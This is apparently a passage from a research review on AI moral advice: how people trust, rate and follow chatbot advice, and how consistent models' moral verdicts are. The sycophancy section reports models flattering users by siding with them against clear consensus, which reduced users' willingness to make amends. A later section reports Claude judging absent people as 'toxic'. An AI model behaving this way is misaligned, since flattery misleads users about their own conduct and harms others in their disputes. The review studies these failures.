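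Garcia and colleagues call this an anti-AI bias and suggest that people favour their own group. However, the researchers did not tell participants who had written each answer, so participants may have suspected a machine because they already found an answer cold or wrong. They did seem to hold this stereotype of machines. Words associated with weighing harms against benefits, such as "lives" and "save", made them less likely to agree with an answer and, in some of the material, more likely to suspect a machine. Yet the models were no more willing overall than people to sacrifice one person for several. The Wharton experiment is better evidence that seeing a machine's name lowers ratings, because the researchers randomly chose who would see it.

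### Length, polish and seriousness

In Aharoni and colleagues' test, GPT-4's passages averaged 405 characters and the students' 324, even though the researchers had told the model to be brief. Once participants knew a machine had written half of the passages, 70% said the two kinds differed in length, and 70% said they differed in word choice. A reply in the same journal, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), attributes the high ratings to style. This would fit GPT-4's biggest lead, which was in perceived intelligence, an impression that *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* links to sophisticated language.

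Garcia and colleagues' results give this explanation less support. Participants were more likely to suspect a machine when answers were longer or had no typing errors, but neither feature consistently affected whether they agreed. The researchers also had GPT-3.5 rewrite davinci-002's answers in plain words, with occasional spelling mistakes and in fewer than 120 characters. Participants then no longer leaned towards the machine in personal dilemmas. This is weak evidence that polish mattered, because cutting an answer to 120 characters removes reasons as well as style. Also, davinci-003's original answers had a statistically significant lead, but davinci-002's did not.

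It is therefore hard to say how much of a high rating comes from style alone. Meincke and colleagues admit that their participants, too, judged the substance of the advice and the writing together. The two are difficult to separate in a moral answer, because a longer answer can mention more of the people affected, and choosing the right word can be part of getting the answer right.

The same style also seems to work better for serious questions than for trivial ones. GPT-4's lead over the students was larger for acts that harm someone than for breaches of convention, such as eating with one's fingers in a restaurant. Garcia and colleagues' participants likewise preferred people's answers on everyday choices and machines' answers on the most distressing dilemmas. In the Wharton experiment, participants were less keen on AI advice after reading it for four of the twenty dilemmas, against the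 general trend, including one about whether to move someone's unattended things on a beach. Meincke and colleagues note that these four were less emotional than the others, and that Appiah had said plainly what to do while GPT-4 had stayed abstract.

A careful, even-handed tone may reassure someone deciding whether to reveal an affair but seem pompous to someone who wants a spot on the beach. This explanation is only a plausible guess, because none of these three studies varied the tone while keeping the content the same. A simpler explanation for personal dilemmas is that readers who agreed with Davinci-003 may just have liked its verdict, since it endorsed the harmful act, such as pushing someone off a bridge, less often than people did.

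### Sound reasons and welcome verdicts

Chatbots often explain their verdicts step by step, which could help readers judge whether to trust them, but only if readers notice when the reasons are bad. *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 800 people online. Each person saw a picture, a short description of a social situation, and an AI model's reasoning and moral verdict.

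The researchers began with sound reasoning written by a version of GPT-4 that can interpret images. They left some of it intact and damaged the rest by removing a necessary step, adding a contradiction or inventing a detail that was not in the picture or the text. They also varied whether the verdict matched or contradicted the label that human annotators had given the situation. Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error, how much they agreed with the verdict, and whether they would trust the system to make similar judgements.

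| Reasoning | Trust when the verdict matched the label | Trust when it contradicted the label |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 4.45 | 1.97 |
| Missing step | 3.72 | 1.98 |
| Contradiction | 3.10 | 1.55 |
| Invented detail | 3.02 | 1.43 |

*Average trust on a scale from 1 to 7, from Park and colleagues.*

Participants trusted a system that gave the expected verdict with a made-up detail (3.02) more than one that gave the opposite verdict with sound reasoning (1.97). Across all participants, trust had a correlation of 0.82 with agreement and −0.45 with finding an error. The first correlation may be inflated because participants answered the question about trust right after the one about agreement. The trust scores in the table are more convincing evidence because the researchers varied the verdict and the reasoning themselves.

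Still, the reasoning affected trust, and an invented detail lowered it by 1.43 points when the verdict was the expected one. The larger problem was that participants often missed errors. They noticed 69% of contradictions and 66% of invented details, but only 39% of missing steps. Of those who saw sound reasoning, 16% reported an error that was not there. People who missed a real error trusted the system about as much as people who had seen sound reasoning. Missing steps were also the most common fault Park and colleagues found in the reasoning of six current models.

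Confident phrases such as "without doubt" made participants less likely to report errors, although they did not raise trust. Participants reported errors 41% of the time when the tone was confident, 47% when it was neutral and 50% when it was hesitant.

Judging an adviser by its answers can work when people are confident in their own, as it seemed to in Pescetelli and Yeung's dot-counting study. But the user with the will asked her assistant because she did not know whether to tell her brother. If she was leaning towards telling him, the assistant's answer will have seemed sensible, and she may not have asked whether secrets really tend to harm families more than money helps them. She would probably have read an argument for silence more critically.

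### Sycophancy

An assistant can benefit from telling people what they want to hear. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studies social sycophancy, in which a model affirms the user's actions or self-image and not just a factual claim. A model can flatter users this way even while contradicting them, for example by answering "I think I did something wrong" with "You did what's right for you".

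To see how common this is, Cheng and colleagues gave eleven models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had found the poster at fault in every case chosen, but the models took the poster's side in 51% of them on average. The Decoder describes one case in which the poster had hung rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human reply was that visitors to such parks are supposed to take their rubbish home, whereas GPT-4o called the poster's intention to clean up "commendable".

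A model that disagrees with the forum's clear consensus half of the time, always in favour of the person asking, is probably not correcting the forum's mistakes, even though the forum is not an authority on ethics and some of its verdicts are surely harsh.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined they had written one of four such posts and read a reply that either supported or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 participants chatted with GPT-4o about a conflict from their own lives. According to a 2025 preprint of the study, the researchers told the model to treat the participant's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite.

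People who had chatted with the supportive model rated themselves 25% more in the right than people who had chatted with the critical one, and were 10% less willing to make amends, for example by apologising. They also rated their model's answers 9% higher in quality and were 13% more willing to return to it with similar questions. The effects on judgement were larger in the experiments with imagined conflicts, where participants felt 62% and 43% more in the right after a supportive reply and were 28% and 21% less willing to make amends.

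The supportive model also gained moral trust. The researchers measured this with items from Malle and Ullman's questionnaire, including whether the model was truthful and had integrity and goodwill. In the chat experiment, moral trust was 9% higher for the supportive model and performance trust was 8% higher. Participants called the supportive model "objective" or "fair" about as often as the critical one, although its instructions had fixed its opinion before the chat began.

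The critical model's opinion was equally fixed, which limits what the chat experiment can show. Nobody had judged the participants' real conflicts, so some of the people the model criticised had presumably done nothing wrong and were right to trust it less. The experiments also had no neutral model, because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. The gap in trust could therefore come from pleasure at the support, annoyance at the criticism, or both. The experiments with imagined conflicts give better evidence of distorted judgement, since other people had at least agreed that the author was at fault.

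In one of those experiments, Cheng and colleagues also made some replies warm and chatty and others neutral. Tone did not change how far participants thought they were in the right, but it had a modest effect on moral trust. Supportive replies had less of an advantage over critical ones when both were warm, perhaps because a friendly manner makes criticism seem better meant.

In the other, they labeled the same AI-written reply as coming from either a person or an AI. The human label raised moral trust by about 1.1 points on a scale from 0 to 7, roughly twice its effect on performance trust and more than the effect of a supportive reply (0.7 points). This matches the Wharton experiment, where answers fared worse when the AI was named. But participants who thought an AI had written the reply were just as likely to accept its view of the quarrel. People can therefore have little moral trust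 in an AI and still become more confident that they were right after reading its reply.

If people prefer answers that take their side, training on their preferences will reward models for doing so, and Cheng and colleagues think it probably already has. A high rating from users is then weak evidence that a newer model gives good moral advice, because the model was trained to earn high ratings.

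## Whether people follow AI moral advice

The user with the will could admire her assistant's answer and still keep her mother's secret, or distrust the assistant and tell her brother anyway. Researchers therefore have to study people's judgements and actions as well as their ratings to learn how much AI moral advice influences them. In several experiments, people said they trusted human advisers more than AI ones but moved towards both kinds of advice by similar amounts. In a more recent experiment, people trusted the AI more, but talking to it had no clear effect on how much money they gave away.

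### An early experiment with ChatGPT

In *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) tested ChatGPT's influence three weeks after its release. They had asked it several times, in different words, whether it was right to sacrifice one person to save five, and its answers were sometimes for the sacrifice and sometimes against. They kept three answers on each side and showed one of the six to each of 1,851 Americans, who then judged one of two trolley problems: whether to divert the trolley towards one person ("switch") or whether to push a large stranger off a bridge to stop it ("bridge"). Some participants read that the advice came from ChatGPT, and others that it came from a moral adviser.

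Participants found the sacrifice more acceptable if they had read advice in favour of it. Knowing that the advice came from ChatGPT did little to reduce its influence, which was about the same as the moral adviser's in the switch version and perhaps slightly weaker in the bridge version, where the difference narrowly missed significance (p = 0.054).

Most participants (80%) said they would have made the same judgement without the advice. Krügel and colleagues could check this because they had assigned the advice at random, so the groups that read opposite advice should have held similar views beforehand. But the judgements participants said they would have made on their own still differed according to the advice they had read. Fewer participants (67%) thought that the others would have made the same judgement without advice.

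The experiment had no group without advice, so it cannot show how many people changed their minds. As planned, the analysis included only the 767 participants who could later identify both the adviser and the advice. People who forgot the advice were presumably less influenced by it, so the effect on everyone who read it was probably smaller.

### Less trust in AI advisers

In *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, Myers and Everett (2025) asked how far participants trusted their adviser, which Krügel and colleagues did not. They ran four studies with 2,604 people. In the first, 1,008 people in the UK considered dilemmas such as whether to smother a crying baby so that enemy soldiers will not find the people hiding in a cellar. Participants gave their own view and then read a recommendation from an AI or a human expert. Some advisers gave a utilitarian answer, based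 on the best overall consequences, while others said that killing is simply wrong.

Participants trusted the AI less than the human when both gave the same advice. They were also less willing to trust the AI on other issues, and said they would blame someone more for following its advice. The gap in trust remained when Myers and Everett controlled for how much participants agreed with the advice. Even participants who agreed with the AI were less likely to expect to agree with it next time.

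Participants also trusted utilitarian advisers less, whether human or AI, when the dilemma required using someone's death as a means to save others. This could be a problem for AI advisers, because Myers and Everett found that people expect them to be utilitarian. That expectation may have some basis, as *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* reports that ChatGPT's advice on the two best-known trolley dilemmas became more utilitarian from one version to the next.

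These ratings measure only trust. Participants in the first study did not judge the dilemma again after reading the advice, so the study does not show whether the advice changed their judgements. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (Claessens et al., 2026) examined both trust and judgement among 6,896 people in 12 countries. People generally trusted human advisers more than AI ones, particularly when the advice was utilitarian, but they still tended to shift their judgements towards the AI's advice, especially when it appealed to duties instead of consequences.

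In a doctoral dissertation at the University of Regensburg, Wolff also found no meaningful difference between the persuasive effects of AI and human advice across four studies. In some of this work, participants made a decision, read advice and then decided again. They changed their decisions much more often when the advice opposed their first choice, and those who found the advice helpful were more likely to change them. This makes it harder to attribute the whole effect to people adopting the advice because they had no view of their own.

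### The promised laptop

*People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) uses dilemmas more ordinary than the trolley problem. In one, someone agrees to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200, then finds it would fetch $300 online. GPT-4o wrote four sentences of advice for each side. The egoistic (self-interested) advice included what the extra $100 could pay for and a prediction that the uncle would understand. The altruistic advice was to keep the promise because doing so would strengthen the uncle's trust.

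The first of their three studies tested whether the adviser's identity matters. Each of 189 people in the UK read six dilemmas, with advice that was either egoistic in all six or altruistic in all six. A label attributed the advice to either ChatGPT or Frederick Shields, a supposed philosopher with a PhD. Participants then marked what should be done, using a scale from −50 (the egoistic option) to 50 (the altruistic one).

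People who read egoistic advice gave answers 13 to 15 points more egoistic than people who read altruistic advice, depending on whether the advice was labelled as coming from a philosopher or from ChatGPT. Participants rated the philosopher as more reliable than ChatGPT (57.6 against 51.1 out of 100) and, when the advice was altruistic, as more trustworthy, but the effect of the advice did not differ significantly between the two. Landes and colleagues conclude that the two were equally persuasive, but the study is too small to show this. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that the true difference could be about 10 points, nearly as large as the effect of the advice.

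The second study varied the AI's record. Landes and colleagues told 490 people they were helping test a new chatbot called AdviceAI, which was really GPT-4o. Participants first judged the laptop dilemma or a similar one about a used car. They then asked the chatbot two questions of their own and read its advice on another dilemma.

The researchers instructed the chatbot, AdviceAI, to be very useful to some participants and to give the others advice that only looked useful. The latter advice was often absurd. When one participant asked how to deal with teammates who were not doing their share, AdviceAI recommended daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plants. All participants then saw the same sensible advice about the first dilemma, presented as if the chatbot had just written it, and judged the dilemma again.

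After the first two questions, participants rated the useful chatbot's advice at 38 and the useless one's at −33, on a scale from −50 to 50. But the useless chatbot's advice changed their moral judgements just as much. This result is more certain than the one about labels. A bad record could have reduced the advice's effect by at most about 5 points out of 24. Guo and Yang's formula, in which each failure lowers trust, would fit the ratings but not the judgements.

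The third study varied the reasons given for the advice. Another 663 people used the useful version of AdviceAI and then read egoistic advice in one of three forms. The first gave the same reasons as before. The second gave only a recommendation, followed by a neutral summary of the dilemma to keep the length similar. The third gave ridiculous reasons, for example that laptops can become sentient and might feel underappreciated if sold for only $200.

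| Study | What participants saw | Change after egoistic advice | Change after altruistic advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Useful past advice | −17.6 | +6.2 |
| 2 | Absurd past advice | −17.6 | +11.5 |
| 3 | Advice with good reasons | about −10 | – |
| 3 | Advice with no reasons | −6.9 | – |
| 3 | Advice with absurd reasons | +6.9 | – |

*Average change in judgement on a 100-point scale, partly calculated from the published estimates in Landes and colleagues. A minus sign means that judgements became more egoistic.*

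Advice with good reasons was not significantly more persuasive than advice with no reasons. Absurd reasons backfired and made people more inclined to keep the promise, although the researchers had not predicted this.

Participants who saw good reasons were more likely to say that the reasons had made them reconsider. But participants across the study mostly said that the AI had not affected their answers, as 80% had in the trolley experiment.

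### Deference or a response to the advice

Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to AI one answer at a time. They think a person checks whether the advice "seems good enough" and, if nothing in it looks wrong, moves towards the recommendation because the AI made it. This worries them because someone who adopts a moral view without weighing the reasons for it may not understand it, though philosophers disagree about how bad that is.

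A larger experiment supports part of this. In *Justification optional*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2026) gave 1,269 people moral advice with or without a justification. Participants were no more likely to accept the advice when it came with a justification. The same was true when they thought the advice came from a human, so if this is deference, it is not limited to advice from machines.

Still, the conclusion goes somewhat beyond the evidence. In the third study, the published averages imply that people who saw good reasons moved about 10 points and people who saw no reasons moved about 7. That difference could easily be due to chance, but the figures are also compatible with good reasons adding as much as 7 points, which would double the effect of a bare recommendation. The study is much better evidence that a recommendation has some effect without reasons than that reasons add nothing.

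The laptop dilemma is also so simple that people can supply the reasons themselves. Anyone who reads "sell it for more money" knows that $100 is useful. A participant who first answered from a sense of family duty might see the recommendation and decide that the money matters more than she had thought, even if the AI never gave that reason. Good reasons would probably make more difference when the decisive consideration is hard to see, such as an obscure legal consequence of keeping the mother's secret.

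Some of the movement may not be due to persuasion. Every participant in the third study received advice, so we can't tell how far their answers would have drifted if the researchers had asked them twice without giving advice. The opposite shifts in the second study show that the direction of the advice matters. But participants who believed they were helping to test AdviceAI may have moved the slider a little to oblige the researchers, without changing their moral views.

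It also seems odd to call this deference when the source's standing makes so little difference. People usually defer to a doctor because they think she knows more than they do, but participants in the second study followed a chatbot that had just recommended interpretive dance. They may have judged it by its latest answer, since their rating of the useless chatbot recovered from −33 to about zero after it gave sensible advice. They may also have reacted to the suggestion itself, whoever made it. A study could test this by giving people a recommendation that they know was chosen by a coin toss. If their views shifted just as much, the AI's supposed judgement would have little to do with the effect.

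*Robots in the moral loop* is a field study in which military cadets received written recommendations from an AI adviser. The cadets' moral judgements were malleable, but this study, too, leaves unclear whether people develop a distinctly moral trust in such advisers or are merely open to influence.

Participants responded at least minimally to the content of the advice, since they rejected the reasons about sentient laptops. But those reasons were so silly that almost anyone would notice. Park and colleagues found that people often miss a gap in an argument when the rest of it reads well. A careless but plausible argument for telling the brother might therefore persuade people as well as a careful one, but Landes and colleagues did not test that kind of advice.

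These results suggest that whether the user follows the advice about her brother might depend less on the hundred correct tax answers she has received than on this answer containing nothing absurd. This is a guess, because a few exchanges with AdviceAI are not much like a long record with one assistant.

### A machine that gives reasons against a human majority

Stated reasons made a large difference in another 2026 experiment. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026) adapted the psychologist Solomon Asch's classic studies, in which people often went along with a group that gave plainly wrong answers. The researchers, who work at a laboratory of the Russian bank Sberbank, gave 165 people 18 moral dilemmas. On 12 of these, the other voices in the experiment gave answers that most people would reject.

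One group joined a video call with six actors who all gave the same answer. Another heard short answers from what they believed was an AI but was actually recordings in a robotic voice. A third heard a similar voice add a sentence or two of justification, such as that one option would preserve more lives. A control group answered alone. The groups were small, at about 41 people each.

Venerina and colleagues scored conformity as the distance from the expected conforming answer, so lower scores mean more conformity. The average score was 1.12 with the human majority, 1.23 with the AI that gave reasons and 1.56 with the AI that did not. They report that the AI that gave reasons was about as influential as the human majority. The difference between those two was not significant, but the study was too small to show that they were equal, and the true difference could be about as large as the one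 between the two AIs. The paper describes the score differently in different places, so the exact figures are hard to interpret.

The clearest difference was in how often participants' spoken answers departed from those they wrote on a private form. The two differed in 56% of cases with the human majority, compared with 2.6% with the AI that gave reasons and 0.8% with the AI that didn't. People seem to have agreed with the group partly to avoid standing out, and one participant said in an interview that a crowd might judge him while an AI could do nothing to him. Venerina and colleagues infer that the AI with reasons changed people's actual views. That is plausible, although participants wrote their answers during the session and nobody asked them again a week later.

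These results seem to conflict with those of Landes and colleagues, but the kind of advice may explain the difference. A recommendation without reasons passes the "good enough" check when it suggests something acceptable, such as selling a laptop for a better price, but not when it goes against common morality. Participants who heard morally objectionable answers without reasons called the AI a "soulless machine" or assumed that its training was unfinished. A short appeal to an ethical principle may have made the same answers look respectable. If so, reasons matter most when a recommendation would otherwise seem wrong, which is also when bad reasons could do the most harm.

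This explanation is untested. The experiment also had no group in which human advisers gave reasons, so it cannot show whether people find reasons from an AI more persuasive than reasons from a person.

### Conversations about real money

In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether advice changes what people do with money, rather than where they move a slider. They entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked how much each would give to the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that provides mosquito nets, if they won. Some participants first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with another participant, and the rest decided without advice. Nobody told the advisers which way to argue. After exclusions, the study had 572 people, including the human advisers.

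| | AI adviser | Human adviser | No adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average donation | £25.80 | £28.30 | £30.40 |
| Trustworthiness of adviser (1 to 7) | 5.64 | 4.35 | – |
| Adviser's words per conversation | 525 | 65 | – |
| Adviser affirmed the person's choice | 87% | 47% | – |
| Adviser suggested an amount | 64% | 33% | – |
| Average amount suggested | £36.70 | £35.90 | – |

*Results from Maier and colleagues.*

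Participants found the AI more trustworthy, rational and convincing than the human advisers, but the differences in donations were not statistically significant. In earlier studies, people saw the same advice under different labels and usually trusted it less when it was labeled as coming from an AI. The reversal here is not very surprising, because participants rated whole conversations, in which the AI wrote eight times as much as the human advisers and shared more facts about the charity. The human advisers were also strangers recruited online rather than philosophers with PhDs. The trust score combined competence with honesty, loyalty and good motives, so performance trust may account for part of the gap.

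Only 64% of participants with human advisers believed they were talking to a person. Maier and colleagues still found more trust in the AI when they looked only at those who did.

Money alone doesn't explain the missing effect on donations, because advice can still influence people when money is involved. Maier and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Margarita Leib and colleagues in which advice to be dishonest made people more dishonest in decisions with real payoffs, whether the advice came from a human or an AI.

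A likelier explanation is that the advisers gave people little to follow. Landes and colleagues chose the direction of the advice in advance, so half of it was bound to favour the altruistic option and half the egoistic one. Maier and colleagues' AI mostly endorsed what participants already planned to do, and it never openly challenged them. When either kind of adviser did suggest an amount, the averages were almost identical, so even people who followed the advice faithfully would have given similar sums. (When the researchers asked the model directly how to divide the money, it gave all £97 to charity 20 times out of 20. In conversation, it adapted to the person it was talking to.)

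On this explanation, people can trust an adviser that has little influence on them, partly because agreeing with people helps to win their trust but doesn't change their plans. Participants who saw their adviser as more agreeable rated it as somewhat more trustworthy, but the correlation was weak for the AI (0.22). The AI's apparent rationality was much more strongly correlated with trust (0.80), so agreement was probably not the main reason for its high ratings.

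The study also does not rule out that the AI had an effect. People who talked to it gave £4.60 less on average than people who had no adviser, and the figures are compatible with a true reduction of up to about £10. Reassuring people about keeping most of the money could plausibly make them slightly less generous, and Maier and colleagues found only weak statistical evidence against such an effect. Changes in both directions could also cancel out in the average. However, most people seem to have stayed close to their first choice, since the amount they named before the chat accounted for roughly two-thirds of the variation in what they finally gave.

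The conversations in the donation study also did not make people significantly more confident in their decisions. By contrast, in Cheng and colleagues' experiments on quarrels, supportive replies left people more convinced that they were in the right. However, Cheng and colleagues compared supportive replies with critical ones, and hardly anyone in the donation study was criticized.

The two kinds of experiment suggest different risks for the user with the will. If she asks a neutral question and the assistant tells her to speak to her brother, she may move towards that answer even if she has a low opinion of the assistant. If she has already said that she wants to tell him, the assistant may just agree, and she may trust it more even though it has given her no independent advice.

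### Moral advice in everyday use

Experimenters give participants moral advice that people have to ask for in ordinary life. Landes and colleagues suspect that AI moral advisers may struggle to attract users, because their participants disliked the idea of being swayed by one. Maier and colleagues cite a 2025 Ipsos survey in which nearly one in five Britons said they had turned to AI for personal advice, though that advice was not necessarily moral.

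*In God We Trust, In AI We Ask*, by Zheng, Law and colleagues, reports two 2025 surveys in which 695 Americans said how often they sought moral advice from a chatbot, from "never" to "once a day or more". People who prayed and attended services more often also asked chatbots for moral advice more often. This may be surprising, since religious people already have scripture and clergy, and Pope Leo XIV has warned against treating AI as an oracle. The correlations were 0.31 and 0.33, so religious practice accounted for about a tenth of the variation in how often people asked.

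Much of the link between religious practice and asking chatbots for moral advice seems to come from a general habit of consulting others. Religious participants also sought more moral advice from non-religious human sources, and this habit statistically accounted for about 70% of the link in the first survey and about 45% in the second. The belief that chatbots are authorities on morality accounted for a little over 20% in each. Zheng and colleagues had expected a belief that moral questions have objectively right answers to help explain the link, but it did not.

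These are correlations from single surveys, so they cannot show that religion leads anyone to consult a chatbot. The link with religious practice was stronger among people with easier access to other advisers, which counts against the idea that people ask machines for moral advice mainly because they have nobody else. By contrast, in Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas's small study, students who distrusted other people were more likely to choose AI. Both findings could be true of different people. Neither study shows whether people who ask for advice follow it.

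Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked at what people actually type. Sharma and McCain work at Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, and they used other Claude models to classify 1.5 million consumer conversations with it from one week in December 2025. They looked for cases in which users hand over their value judgements, and sorted these by severity:

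- In mild cases, the user occasionally asks for the AI's opinion on values but keeps the final say.
- In moderate cases, the user regularly relies on the AI to decide what is right or wrong, for example by asking whether she is a good person.
- In severe cases, the user systematically leaves moral judgement to the AI, perhaps saying that she trusts only its ethical guidance.

Severe cases made up between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations. At 100 million conversations a day, a figure Sharma and colleagues use for illustration, that would mean at least 10,000 severe cases daily. The share is low partly because about 40% of the conversations studied concerned software. When the researchers counted both moderate and severe cases and included two related problems, distorted beliefs and handing over personal decisions, the rate was about 8% in conversations about relationships and lifestyle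 and below 1% in those about software.

In some conversations, Claude judged people it knew only from the user's account. It called them "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told the user what to do about the relationship, without asking what the user valued. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe problems of these kinds. They may have liked being told what to do, or the advice may have been good but misclassified as a problem.

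Most everyday moral questions fall outside the serious categories. A single question about whether to tell a brother about a will would be rated mild at most, even if the user did exactly what the assistant said. The classifications are also approximate. Sharma and colleagues report that more than 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, including "none", and rating a moderate case as mild would still fall within that margin.

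The researchers also looked for signs that users regretted the AI's influence or had acted on false beliefs. Some users had sent messages written by Claude and later said things like "it wasn't me", but the researchers found no case in which a user had clearly adopted a moral judgement at odds with her own values. This is weak evidence that it does not happen, because a user who regrets following moral advice may never go back to tell the chatbot. She may not even know that the advice changed her mind, like the people in the trolley experiment who thought they would have reached the same judgement alone.

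## What a model's moral answers can support

After reading that she should tell her brother, the user with the will might draw any of three conclusions, each of which needs its own evidence. She might conclude that this answer is right. She might also decide that the assistant judges such questions well, and bring it the next one. Or she could conclude that it will act well, and let it handle the letters and emails about her mother's estate.

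Evidence that the answer is right has to come from the case itself. She needs to know whether wills become public at probate where she lives, why her mother asked for secrecy, and what her brother would lose if the secret were kept, and then weigh these against each other. Her opinion of the assistant is irrelevant, because the same argument would be just as good in an anonymous note.

The claim that the assistant judges family dilemmas well covers many answers. A single answer is one case, and she can count it as a success only if she has another way to tell that it was right. To support the claim, she would need to know how the assistant does on many family dilemmas, including some where the right answer is unwelcome to the person asking. A good record on these would give her some reason to accept an answer she could not check.

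The claim that the assistant will act well also depends on its moral motivation. To support this claim, someone has to observe what the assistant does when a bad act would help it finish a job, preferably when nothing suggests that it is being tested.

A model's success in mathematics, coding and factual questions provides little evidence that its moral answers are sound. A computer can check a proof line by line, and a program either passes its tests or fails them, so developers can reward correct answers in training and count the errors afterwards. Moral advice has no answer key, so developers cannot train or grade a model on it in the same way. Some of the skill still carries over, since a model that reasons well may notice when advice contradicts itself. Success in these fields is even weaker evidence of how a model will behave, since skill at reaching goals does not determine which goals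 it has.

### Tests that need no answer key

Moral advice rarely produces feedback, partly because a user who follows advice to tell her brother a secret never sees what would have happened if she had kept quiet. The outcome she does see doesn't show whether the advice was good, because a reckless disclosure can turn out well by luck. Her brother, who suffers much of the harm if the advice is bad, never speaks to the assistant.

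Even without knowing the right answers, testers can check whether a model's verdict stays the same when only the wording of a question changes, and whether it shifts when a morally important fact changes. They can also ask the model whether an act is wrong and then see whether it performs that act.

Another test changes a detail that should not matter. Xu, Zhu and Yan, in *Bias in Decision-Making for AI's Ethical Dilemmas*, ran 50,400 trials with nine models, including versions of ChatGPT and Claude, on four dilemmas involving characteristics that discrimination law protects, such as race and sex. The models' choices shifted with these characteristics. A tester can count this as a fault without knowing whom the model should have favoured, as long as the characteristic really is irrelevant. (That isn't always so. A disability may be a good reason to help someone first.)

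### How inconsistency limits accuracy

Inconsistent verdicts also limit how often a model can be right. Suppose a tester gives a model a set of yes-or-no dilemmas, each in two wordings that mean the same thing. Let *f* be the fraction of dilemmas in which the model recommends an act under one wording and advises against it under the other.

- If the verdict flips, exactly one of the two answers is right, so accuracy on that dilemma is 1/2.
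- If it does not flip, the answers are both right or both wrong, so accuracy is at most 1.

The average accuracy over both wordings is therefore

accuracy ≤ (1 − f) × 1 + f × 1/2 = 1 − f/2.

If verdicts flip in 30% of cases, the model cannot be right more than 85% of the time.

This is an upper limit on accuracy, not an estimate. A model that never flips could still be wrong every time, and a model that flips in 30% of cases could be wrong in all the others, which would make its accuracy only 15%.

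The derivation assumes that each dilemma has one right verdict, which is the same under both wordings. If telling the brother and keeping quiet were both permissible, a flip would not be an error, though the user would be getting a nearly random answer. The derivation also assumes that the model gives a definite verdict, so a tester must set aside answers such as "it depends" or count them separately. Language models choose their words partly at random, so some flips would occur even if the wording stayed the same. The ceiling still holds for the answers the tester collected, but those flips don't show that wording matters.

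The average also counts the two wordings equally. If the model makes all its errors under a wording that people rarely use, its users will get correct answers more often than the ceiling suggests. The ceiling then becomes 1 − f × m, where *m* is the share of questions asked in the rarer wording. If 30% of answers flip and only one user in ten chooses that wording, the ceiling is 97%.

### Biases towards inaction and towards "no"

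*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) found that models' verdicts depend on wording. Its first study compared GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3 with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 realistic dilemmas. The researchers asked the models either to give advice or to answer as a participant would. When a dilemma set self-interest against the good of a group, the models were more altruistic than people. When it set the best overall result against a moral rule, the models usually favoured doing nothing, a tendency called omission bias, and they showed it more strongly than people did.

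The second study, with 490 people, confirmed the omission bias and also found that all the models except GPT-4o tended to answer "no" however the question was worded, whereas people did not. If a user asks "Should I tell my brother?" and then "Should I keep this from my brother?", an assistant that says no both times has given opposite recommendations. A model that always said "no" would reverse its advice in every case, and it would be right exactly half of the time because only one answer in each pair could be correct.

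The omission bias is harder to assess. Many people think doing harm is worse than allowing it, so a preference for inaction may be defensible. An adviser who has heard only one side of a quarrel also has good reason to be cautious. A model that leans further towards inaction than most Americans is therefore not necessarily wrong. The bias towards "no" has no such defence, since nobody thinks the form of a question changes what a person ought to do.

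The consistency test would also miss the omission bias. A model that always recommended inaction would give the same verdict under every equivalent wording, so its *f* would be zero.

### Small changes of wording that change the meaning

An adviser should also change its verdict when a small change in wording alters what happened. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) took 30 short moral scenarios from earlier research and altered a few words in each, sometimes a single letter, to change the meaning. They asked 374 Americans to rate either the original or the altered versions from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical). They gave both versions to GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1 70b and CENTAUR, a version of Llama trained on answers from psychology experiments.

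| Scenario, with the changed words | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Campaigning to release *wrongfully* / *rightfully* convicted prisoners | 2.60 / −1.35 | 3.86 / 3.81 |
| Cutting off a local elder's beard to *shame* / *shave* him | −2.94 / 0.48 | −3.90 / −3.82 |
| Paying off debts before buying *things for oneself* / *food for one's children* | 2.56 / −0.32 | 3.70 / 3.81 |
| Setting traps to kill *stray cats* / *rats* | −2.78 / 1.24 | −3.96 / −1.59 |

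*Average ratings of the original and the altered version, from Schröder and colleagues.*

On the original scenarios, the models' average ratings correlated almost perfectly with people's (0.97 to 0.99). On the altered ones, the correlations fell to between 0.46 and 0.64. People's average ratings moved by 2.20 points between versions, compared with 0.42 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 1.18 for Llama and 1.25 for CENTAUR. Schröder and colleagues conclude that the models responded more to similar wording than to meaning. The evidence is stronger for the two GPT models, because a direct test of whether Llama and CENTAUR responded less than people to the changes was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

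Some of the altered scenarios are also very odd. One is about closing a lift door on "an elderly mosquito", and participants may not have known how to judge it. Their ratings of the altered versions were mostly more spread out, so an average near zero can mean that people disagreed, not that they all saw the act as neutral. But the prisoner scenario is clear. If a model rates freeing the guilty and freeing the innocent as equally admirable, its ratings don't reflect the difference that mattered in the scenario.

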